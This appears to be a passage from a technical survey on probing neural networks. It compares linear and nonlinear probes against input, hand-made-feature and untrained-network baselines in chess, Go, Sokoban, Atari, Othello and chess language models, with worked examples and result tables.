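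The same study probed single squares on hard levels and reached F1 scores of 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for agent directions. These are lower than most of the scores above, but the moves may also be harder to predict from the board on harder levels. An input baseline on the same levels would help show whether the lower scores are due to the network or the puzzles.

### The raw board as layer 0 in Go

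In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) treated the raw board as another layer to probe. They collected about 10,000 Go games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on the moves. They then fitted logistic probes to every layer of two networks, counting the input as layer 0. One network was trained to imitate human players, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning.

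The probes had two kinds of labels. The first marked four board patterns that simple rules could detect: walls (four or more stones in a row), cuts, eyes and ladders. The second recorded whether the comment on a position contained each of 30 Go terms, such as "atari", a threat to capture. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

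| Labels | Imitation network | Reinforcement-learning network | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 | early layers |
| Words in comments | 0.68 | 0.70 | later layers |

Each average uses the best layer for each label, and the raw board is one of the candidates, so the 0.96 for patterns is not evidence of a gain over the input. The position of the best layer is more informative. A wall is a few neighbouring stones, which the first convolutions can detect, so early layers should do best. When the best layer for a word is a late one, that layer has beaten the raw board, and the network has made something related to the word easier to read.

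The probe scores may partly reflect something as simple as the stage of the game. The three most predictable words were "pincer" (an attack on an approach to a corner; 0.91 in both networks), "joseki" (a standard sequence of moves) and "fuseki" (the opening phase). All three are typical of the early game, when few stones are on the board, and a weighted sum can count stones. A probe that received only the number of stones would show how much of these scores comes from the stage of the game. Tomlin and colleagues did find that the terms were more predictable from the trained imitation network than from a randomly initialised copy, and more predictable than 60 ordinary words from the comments. Both differences were highly significant, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were large.

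Layer 0 also differs between the networks. The imitation network's seven input planes separate stones by their group's number of liberties, the empty points next to it. A group in atari has exactly one liberty, so this encoding makes such groups much easier to find. The other network instead receives a partial history of the game, which may help with "ko", a repeated capture that depends on the previous move. It scores 0.86 for that word, against 0.80 for the imitation network. The researchers suggest that the encodings may explain the difference.

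### Hand-made features and combined probes

A baseline made from a few well-chosen features can be harder to beat than one that receives the raw input. Garg's Othello comparison includes such a baseline for Othello-GPT, a network that receives a game as a list of moves and predicts the next one. The features recorded which player had placed each disc, but ignored the rule that later moves flip discs to the other colour. They predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. The published linear probe on the network had reached 0.74, which was above the chance level of 0.46 but below the baseline. With labels for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the network probe reached 0.99 and the features 0.81, so in that case the network had clearly made the effect of the flips linearly decodable.

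Garg expresses such results as a share of the possible improvement:

share = (network score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

For the black-and-white labels this is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. When no single baseline is the obvious choice, Garg recommends a nested series, in which each baseline receives the previous one's input plus something more. The Sokoban patches from 1x1 to 7x7 form such a series, so the reader can see at which size the network's advantage shrinks.

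Subtracting a baseline can also hide information that the network adds. Suppose a concept is the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance. If the baseline features contain only one of them and the activations contain only the other, each probe has an r² of 0.5 and the difference is zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the probe both sources together:

gain = score(features and activations) − score(features alone)

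In the example, the combined probe has an r² of 1, so the gain is 0.5. If the activations contain only information already in the features, the gain is zero.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) used this design in Sokoban with a much stronger predictor, a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer. The predictor received the whole board and the agent's current action, and had to predict all of the next five actions correctly. For MuZero, a program that searches ahead with a learned model of the game, the predictor succeeded 40% of the time. Adding the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most to the input raised this to 87%.

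Adding the hidden state brought only a moderate improvement for a DRC agent, as did adding a hidden layer for IMPALA, an agent that shows no sign of planning. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans or may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The IMPALA result suggests that the easier form accounts for at least part of the gain. A strong baseline with the whole board therefore supports a more cautious view of a DRC agent than the 1x1 comparison does, though the two studies have different prediction targets.

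### Training a model to find the upper bound

A nonlinear baseline on the whole board estimates the best possible score if it has enough capacity and data. Pálsson and Björnsson describe getting this upper bound by training a dedicated model to predict the concept from the input. They consider this very resource-intensive because the model would probably have to be larger than an ordinary probe and might need about as much data as the original network. A study with a hundred concepts would need a hundred such models, or one large model with a hundred outputs.

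The MuZero result shows how far a trained predictor can fall short of the best possible prediction from the board. Sokoban has no randomness, and MuZero's choices depend on the board and its fixed weights, so a powerful enough predictor could in principle reproduce the search. The predictor that Chung and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples reached 40%. That is a fair baseline for a learner with this much data, but not an upper bound. Garg warns that setting the upper bound too low makes the network's share of the possible improvement look too large.

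A trained upper bound is unnecessary for engine concepts, whose limit is always 1. It is more useful for labels such as the words in Go comments. Reviewers often leave obvious things unmentioned, so even a perfect understanding of the position would not predict their words exactly, and an average of 0.68 could be close to the limit or far below it.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) is one of the few studies of games to include a fully supervised network for comparison. It used linear probes, each trained on 35,000 frames, to compare ways of learning about a game's state without labels. It also reported scores for a majority-class baseline, a random convolutional network and the supervised network. Its proposed method, ST-DIM, scored well below the supervised network. Both worked from the same frames, so the missing information was in the images but was not linearly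 decodable from ST-DIM's representation.

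## Why networks with random weights already make concepts readable

A linear probe can read many concepts from the activations of a network with random weights, even though the network has learned nothing about its game. It can read some of them more accurately from the activations than from the network's input. Random layers preserve much of what a linear probe could already read from the input, and their nonlinear units add new functions of the input that the probe can use.

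### Random layers keep linear readouts

Suppose that a layer multiplies the input x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows, giving z = Ax. If m is at least n and the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, then with probability 1 no column of A is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with this property has full column rank, and AᵀA then has an inverse. For any weights w that read a concept from the input, the weights

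v = A(AᵀA)⁻¹w

read the same concept from the layer, because

v · z = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀAx = w · x

The material balance therefore keeps its r² of 1 after a random linear layer. However, a layer with fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n) loses some readouts. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the r² of a concept that was exactly readable falls to m/n on average.

AlphaZero's layers also set negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Two units with opposite weights undo the loss, since

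ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t

The identity t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) gives 3 − 0 for t = 3 and 0 − 2 for t = −2. A random layer is very unlikely to contain units with exactly opposite weights, but a probe can still approximate a linear function w · x by combining many random units. Let unit k compute ReLU(uₖ · x), where the entries of uₖ come from a standard normal distribution. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the average of u · ReLU(u · x) over random draws of u is half the average of u(u · x) plus half the average of u|u · x|. The first average is x, and the second is zero because the terms for u and −u cancel, so the total is x/2. With m units, a probe that gives unit k the weight 2(w · uₖ)/m therefore approximates w · x, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A fitted probe can usually find better weights than these.

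Residual connections help to carry the input through many layers. From its second layer on, AlphaZero computes

new activations = ReLU(old activations + g(old activations))

where g stands for the two convolutions with their normalisation. The old activations are never negative, so the ReLU changes a number only when g subtracts more than was there. An activation of 0.8 with a g of −0.3 becomes 0.5, which still depends on the old value. An activation of 0.2 becomes 0, and that unit's old value is lost.

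A random transformation can preserve a readout but increase the total absolute weight it needs. Reading "the mover has a queen on d1" from the input encoding takes a single weight of 1. If a random rotation mixes the 1,344 numbers that describe one position, the same readout needs weights on nearly all of the mixed numbers, with absolute values that add up to about 0.8 × √1,344, or 29. For one side's material, the total only about doubles, from 1,328 to 2,600, because that readout already used hundreds of inputs. A penalty on absolute weights, such as the one McGrath and colleagues used, can therefore make an untrained network score below its input even when no information is lost.

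### Random units add nonlinear functions

The concept "only one side has a queen" is an exclusive or, which no linear probe on the encoding can compute exactly. Let a be 1 if the mover has a queen and b be 1 if the opponent has one, and take three units with arbitrary weights:

h₁ = ReLU(0.6a − 0.35b)
h₂ = ReLU(−1.4a + 1.3b)
h₃ = ReLU(0.4a + 0.6b)

A probe on these units can compute the concept exactly:

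| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody trained the three units to detect queens. Only the last column's weights, which belong to the probe, depend on the concept.

A unit whose weights for a and b have the same sign, such as h₃, adds nothing because its output is either a weighted sum of a and b or always zero. A unit whose weights have opposite signs responds to the combination of a and b. If the probe can also read a and b directly, one such unit is enough, because any function of the four cases is then a weighted sum of a constant, a, b and that unit's output. Each random unit has a probability of 1/2 of having weights with opposite signs, so the probability that at least one of three units does is 7/8.

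Random-feature methods in machine learning use this effect deliberately, fixing the hidden weights at random values and training only a linear readout. The proof in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) builds a separating direction from units that output zero on a whole group of inputs, much as h₂ is zero except when only the opponent has a queen. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, extended such results to classes that stretch to infinity. If each class is made up of convex pieces that meet certain geometric conditions, two sufficiently wide random layers very probably make the classes linearly separable. They also give a counterexample, made of parallel strips that continue forever, which random networks of any fixed depth and width cannot separate.

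Chess has no such strips, because there are finitely many encodings and any two different ones lie some distance apart. Each encoding can serve as its own convex piece, so in principle a wide enough untrained network would let a linear probe read any yes-or-no concept perfectly. The theorem guarantees little about networks of a practical size, though, because the width it requires can grow exponentially with the number of convex pieces in a class. It also assumes that each unit receives the whole input, which is not true of a convolution.

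### Why the new functions are mostly local

Each AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations (8 × 8 × 256). That is about twelve times the 1,344 numbers (8 × 8 × 21) that describe a single position, and just over twice the 7,616 numbers in the usual input. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe therefore has many more numbers to work with when it reads even an untrained network than when it reads the input.

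A probe can't read every nonlinear concept from these extra numbers. There are 290,304 combinations of one piece on one square and another piece on a different square. If a concept depended equally on all of them and they varied independently, a probe on 16,384 random units could reach an average r² of at most about 0.06. Real concepts depend on fewer combinations, some of which are common, so a probe can do better than that. Training doesn't add units to a layer, but it changes which functions they compute.

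Convolutions limit the choice further. A unit after the first convolution only receives input from its own square and the adjacent ones, so it can combine a king with a pawn beside it but not a queen on d1 with a queen on d8. Further convolutions widen the area, but in a random network distant squares have little influence. The pin from the opening example has a rook on e1, a knight on e5 and a king on e8. If we ignore rectification and residual connections, each input square contributes to the variance of a unit on e5 after four convolutions in proportion to the number of paths from that square to e5, moving at most one square per convolution. There are 361 paths from e5 itself, 76 from e8 and 19 from e1, so the rook's square contributes only a nineteenth as much as the knight's. Residual connections further increase the relative contribution of the unit's own square.

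An untrained convolutional network should beat the input baseline most clearly on concepts that combine neighbouring squares, such as a pawn attacking a piece, and less clearly on long-range pins. McGrath and colleagues argue that distance also matters in trained AlphaZero networks, where a possible capture of the queen is readable in early layers only if the attacker is nearby, and long-range captures become readable in later layers. The same gain over the untrained network is more impressive for a long-range concept than for a local one only if the researcher has checked that both had the same chance to improve.

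### When a random network does worse than its input

Depth can also hurt. Consider very wide random ReLU layers with no constants, normalisation or residual connections. If two inputs have a cosine similarity of ρ, their activations after one layer have a similarity of

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

Two inputs at right angles start with a similarity of ρ = 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and about 0.95 after twenty. As the activations for different positions point in increasingly similar directions, the probe must rely on smaller and smaller differences between them. It can still use these differences if its weights are large, but a penalty on weight size discourages this, and any noise in the fit matters more. Residual connections slow the rise in similarity, and normalisation can remove part of what the activations have in common.

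*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measured such a loss in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using linear probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations. The probes reached an r² of about 0.45 on the trained word embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the network. When the embeddings passed through blocks with random weights, the score fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. Probes scored higher on the trained blocks than on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far larger than the variation between random networks. A comparison with random blocks alone would not have shown that the embeddings already contained much of the geography.

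The loss does not always occur. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026), untrained vision transformers scored 0.20 on a benchmark of biological relationships before the first layer and 0.19 after each of the layers tested. Making the networks larger barely changed the result.

### Random encoders on Atari games

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* is an early test of random encoders on 22 Atari 2600 games, which keep their state in 128 bytes of memory. Anand and colleagues used commented versions of the games' code to find which bytes stored object positions, the score, remaining lives and similar facts. These values served as the labels. The encoders shared a basic convolutional architecture that turned each 160 × 210 frame into 256 numbers, and linear probes predicted the labels from those numbers. Some encoders learned without labels, including an autoencoder that reconstructed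 frames and ST-DIM, which learned to match parts of consecutive frames. The supervised encoder trained on the labels together with its probes.

The table shows F1 scores, averaged across label categories, on frames from an agent that moved at random. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement achieved, calculated with Garg's formula. The random encoder's score is the baseline, and the supervised encoder's score is treated as the best possible.

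| Game | Majority class | Random | Autoencoder | ST-DIM | Supervised | ST-DIM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| River Raid | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

On average, the random encoder achieves more than half of ST-DIM's improvement over the majority-class baseline. In River Raid, the majority-class baseline scores 0.04, random weights reach 0.34, and ST-DIM reaches 0.36, so training adds only 0.02. In Pong, nearly all of the improvement comes from training.

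Freeway shows that training can remove readable information. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and most of the labels are positions of objects other than the player. The autoencoder did no better in this game than guessing the most common value. Anand and colleagues note that models trained to reconstruct whole frames are penalized little for ignoring a few pixels, which probably explains much of this failure. A random encoder has no objective that would lead it to discard the cars. CPC, which learns by predicting its own later activations, scored 0.47 in Freeway, slightly below the random encoder.

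The random encoder scored higher than the autoencoder on average, but it won in nine games, lost in eleven and tied in two. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge.

Unlike AlphaZero's layers, these encoders compress their input, so the random encoder's success needs a different explanation. A few moving objects and counters determine most of the changes in an Atari frame, so 256 numbers can distinguish many of the frames that occur. If the 33,600 pixels were independent, a random linear map to 256 numbers would preserve less than 1% of a typical readout's variance. Anand and colleagues suggest that the convolutional architecture also suits such images. The random encoder reached 0.58 for scores, clocks, lives and other displays, but only 0.19 for the positions of small objects, where the majority-class baseline was 0.14. The results were similar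 on frames from a trained agent.

Later work has found cases where training added almost nothing to what a linear probe could read. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step from known chemical reactions. Probes predicted physical and chemical properties well from its activations, but they also did so from those of an untrained network with the same architecture. Even for drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the untrained network's score was within 0.005 of the trained network's. They concluded that the probe results reflected the architecture and the description of each atom in the input. The network pools its activations over all atoms, and many of the properties depend heavily on how many atoms of each kind a molecule has, much as material in chess depends on how many pieces of each kind are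 on the board.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers have repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept. They often ask a language model to describe a feature, then test how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

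Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies of them with random weights. The descriptions often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially among the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

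Random layers may keep concepts readable because they preserve sparse structure in their input. If the input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Ds with most entries of s equal to zero, then multiplying by a random weight matrix A gives Ax = (AD)s. The dictionary changes, but the same few entries of s remain active. Features of language can therefore remain easy to describe after passing through random weights. Heap and colleagues also found evidence in toy models that random ReLU networks can make their inputs look sparser. However, the features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to individual words in later layers.

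The difference was much clearer in board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of chess and Othello and checked the features against the true board using two metrics, coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 of the best single feature for each piece on each square, averaged over all of them. Reconstruction is the F1 for the whole board, using only features that indicate a piece with at least 95% precision.

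| Game | Measure | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Chess | Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Othello | Coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Othello | Reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse structure in language tends to match meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear sparsely in the data. These networks receive lists of moves, so they have to compute even a knight's location, which AlphaZero's encoding gives directly. Karvonen and colleagues also scored features differently, by comparing them with known facts rather than with descriptions made to fit them. A near-zero reconstruction score still doesn't show that a linear probe would fail on the random network, since the probe can combine all the activations, while the measure requires individual features of high precision.

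*SAEBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B, and here too the result depended on the measure. Autoencoders on the trained version scored much higher on most measures that used labels, but only slightly higher on automatic descriptions. Those on the random version scored higher on one measure, which removes features and records the effect on a probe. The paper warns that this last comparison may be misleading, because probes on the random network were much less accurate before any features were removed.

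*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features directly in the activations of three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, copies of the models with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that random projection preserves.

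Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a few features had to predict a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. This comparison tests the autoencoder, as a control task tests a probe, and does not measure what training added to the language model.

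### How to build an untrained-network baseline

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, including its width, residual connections and input format, and its weights should be drawn from the same distribution as the trained network's starting weights. These details can matter a great deal. For example, some implementations start each residual block with its final scale factor at zero, so all later layers copy the first. A baseline with ordinary random weights in every block would then be a different network.

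Heap and colleagues tested two sets of random weights for Pythia. One was its weights from before training, and the other was drawn at random with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than the untrained networks did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. The weights from before training are the right baseline for measuring what training as a whole adds. Redrawn weights test whether the size of the trained weights, without their arrangement, is enough to explain a result.

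Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps Pythia's trained embeddings, which isolates what the later blocks add but includes everything the embeddings learned in the baseline. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes random-weight models as a matched reference that shows whether training improves prediction beyond the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout; shuffling the labels would not test this.

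AlphaZero's blocks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. A trained network normally uses averages stored during training. A new network in common software starts with a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, so in evaluation mode it hardly normalises. Its activations may then grow or shrink from layer to layer, and AlphaZero also cuts off any activation above 15. To treat the two networks alike, a researcher can run a sample of positions through the untrained network, store the resulting means and variances without changing any weights, and then freeze the network.

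The probe's inputs should also have the same scale in both networks, because small activations need larger weights, which the probe's weight penalty discourages. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation on the training positions equalizes the scale. The strength of the penalty still needs to be tuned separately for each network and layer, over a wide range, because random layers tend to spread a concept over many units. A penalty chosen for the trained network could make the untrained one look worse than it is. If the trained network's score comes from the best of 20 layers, the untrained network's score should too, with the layer chosen on validation positions and not on the test set.

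One random network is not enough, since some draws happen to suit a concept better than others. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, the standard deviation over three random versions of the same small convolutional network was 0.007 on one part of a benchmark and 0.030 on another. A gain of 0.03 would be convincing in the first case and unremarkable in the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test with B untrained networks:

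p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With five untrained networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17, even if the trained network beats them all. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 untrained networks. The paper used 100 random versions of BERT, a language model, to test probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

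A small p-value doesn't mean a large gain, so researchers should also report the average gain over the random networks and the spread among them. The test also covers only one trained network. Researchers need several training runs to learn whether the training method reliably produces the concept. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probes on a second AlphaZero run and found that concepts developed in much the same way.

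## Board positions and future moves in trained and untrained networks

Unlike AlphaZero, language models of games receive only a list of moves, so their baselines must measure how much of the board a probe can recover from that list alone. Researchers usually probe a copy of the network with random weights, given the same list. Early work on Othello shows that this comparison can mislead when the probe's labels do not match how the network represents the board.

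### What a list of Othello moves gives away

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Discs never leave the board, but each move turns over the opposing discs it encloses in a line. If Black has a disc on E5 and opens on C5, the white disc on D5 becomes black.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT, which has eight layers with 512 activations each, in *Emergent World Representations*. After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

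Let x(t, s) be 1 if move t was on square s, and 0 otherwise. Outside the four central squares, which are never empty, a square is occupied exactly when

Σₜ x(t, s) = 1

In Othello, a weighted sum of the input can compute whether a square is occupied. It can also compute a disc's colour when it was placed, as long as nobody has had to pass, because Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. But whether a disc flips depends on the contents of several squares in a line, as a pin does in chess, and no weighted sum of the moves can compute that.

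After t moves in Othello, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty. Averaged over the positions after moves 1 to 59, 30 squares (47%) are empty, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. Li and colleagues give this error as 52.95% in their main text but 47% in a footnote, which must be the share of correct predictions. A probe that identifies occupied squares perfectly but guesses their colours at random is wrong on half of them, or about 26.5% of all squares.

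The disc-placement baseline that Garg used was the strongest of three, with an accuracy of 0.80, but it was right on only 64% of the occupied squares. A model given only the square and the move number reached 0.62, and adding information about the last four moves raised this to 0.66.

### A small gain and a large one from the same activations

Li and colleagues fitted two kinds of probe to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. One was linear, and the other had a hidden layer, so it could also learn nonlinear functions of the activations. The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

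| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained on championship games | Linear, trained on random games | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, trained on championship games | Nonlinear, trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
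| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Probe errors on the untrained network are close to the 26.5% expected from occupancy alone. This makes sense, because random weights preserve much of the input and occupancy is a sum over the input. At the best layers, training lowers the linear probe's error by only 6.3 percentage points, from 26.7% to 20.4%, but it lowers the nonlinear probe's error by 23.7 points, from 25.4% to 1.7%. On random weights, the nonlinear probe does little better than the linear one, so its success on the trained network cannot come from its extra capacity alone.

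Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. The claim that it represents the board has held up, but the claim that the representation isn't linear depended on the labels used for the probes.

### Mine or yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got at least 99% of the squares right in the later layers.

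The reason is the same exclusive or that arose when chess labels and the board faced different ways. A disc's colour is the exclusive or of whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", and a network can make both of these linearly decodable without making the colour linearly decodable. If the four combinations are about equally common, a linear probe can do no better than chance on colour, and its expected error is again about 26.5%. With black-or-white labels, a linear probe can therefore score almost the same on a network that tracks every flip perfectly as on one with random weights. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it can compute the exclusive or.

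The next table gives the errors that Nanda and colleagues found, again in percent.

| Probe and labels | Before layer 1 | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 37.8 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 25.6 | – |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 36.6 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | – |
| Linear, mine or yours | – | 9.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

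The paper prints the mine-or-yours results one column further to the left, which would put an error of 9.1% before the first layer. That is very unlikely, because the activations before any attention depend only on the latest move and its number, and Garg's model, which was given the last four moves, was wrong on 34% of squares. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the experiment with a network they had trained. Their probes' errors after layers 1 to 8 match the shifted row to within 0.1 percentage points. Their linear probes were wrong on about 25% of squares with black-or-white labels, as in Nanda and colleagues' study.

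Nanda and colleagues also report two baselines. Choosing the most likely content for each square at each move number gives an error of 38.2%, which agrees with Garg's figure for the same information. Their probe on a randomly initialised network has an error of 63% to 66%, depending on the layer, which is about the same as guessing among three answers and worse than always answering "empty". Li and colleagues had found an error of only 27% to 29% with random weights. Nanda and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a properly fitted probe should do at least as well as a constant answer, so their figures are not a usable untrained-network baseline.

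Garg's results suggest what a usable random-network baseline might score. With mine-or-yours labels, a linear model given the player who placed each disc reached an accuracy of 0.80. A random network is unlikely to compute which discs have been flipped, so it should score between the 0.73 from occupancy and 0.80. The trained network's 0.99 would still be a large gain over that.

A small gain over an untrained network can therefore mean that training added little, or that the researcher chose labels that the probe cannot read from what training added. Researchers can try to tell these apart by using a nonlinear probe or labels from the mover's side. The second worked better with little data in Garg's experiments. With only about 4,700 positions per square for fitting, the nonlinear black-or-white probe reached 0.89, well below the 0.98 that Li and colleagues had obtained with more data, but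 the linear mine-or-yours probe still reached 0.99.

The network's attention patterns fit the new labels. Attention lets the activations at one move draw on those at earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that do this, draw only on every other move, so each collects the moves of either the player to move or the opponent. The first layer's attention also carries forward information about which squares players have used. A linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that attention step and 98.9% immediately after it.

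### Other Othello networks and rules

The linear representation does not require a large network. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks as small as one layer with one attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Mine-or-yours probes after the first layer were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In another, it removes the enclosed discs. Mine-or-yours probes remained accurate in every variant, though less so in early layers and in networks trained on two games at once. Removing discs makes the test harder because a square can become empty again after someone plays on it. The simple sum for occupancy then fails, and probes should recover less of the board from an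 untrained network.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. They compared the probes' weights for the two versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.03 at first, no better than for shuffled probes. After they rotated one set of weights to fit the other as well as possible, it rose to 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even unrelated vectors closer together, so this result should be compared with the 0.68 that the best rotation gave for shuffled probes.

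Even if a probe can read the board from a network, the network may not use the board when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper on testing for world models, fine-tuned Othello networks on small new tasks and examined how they generalised from the examples. Networks that had learned to make nearly 100% legal moves did not rely on the board to generalise.

### Chess from the written record of a game

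A chess position is harder to reconstruct from a list of moves, because the usual notation for a knight's move to f3 is "Nf3", which omits the square the knight came from. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

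A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of six piece types from either side, making 13 classes. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The best probes were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with 75.0% and 74.7% on copies with random weights. The table gives F1 scores, with ranges that cover both networks and both sides.

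| Content of the square | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.983–0.998 | 0.644–0.684 |
| Rook | 0.973–0.995 | 0.635–0.647 |
| Pawn | 0.980–0.997 | 0.602–0.641 |
| Queen | 0.986–0.998 | 0.569–0.576 |
| Knight | 0.986–0.997 | 0.473–0.519 |
| Bishop | 0.985–0.998 | 0.475–0.489 |
| Empty | 0.993–0.997 | 0.818–0.821 |

Probes on untrained networks score highest for empty squares largely because empty squares are common. Half the board is empty at the start, and captures empty more of it. If two thirds of the squares are empty, a probe that always predicts "empty" has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A white king occupies one square in 64, so always predicting "white king" would give an F1 of only 0.03. The untrained networks' F1 of 0.82 for empty squares is therefore a weaker result than their F1 of about 0.66 for kings.

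Guessing also accounts for a good deal of the piece scores, because each square has its own probe, which can learn what usually stands there. Rooks often stay on their starting squares for much of the game, and kings tend to stay on theirs or castle to a predictable square, whereas knights and bishops usually move early. This probably explains the order of the scores in the right-hand column. A baseline like that of Nanda and colleagues, which gives the most likely content for each square and move number, would directly measure how much guessing contributes.

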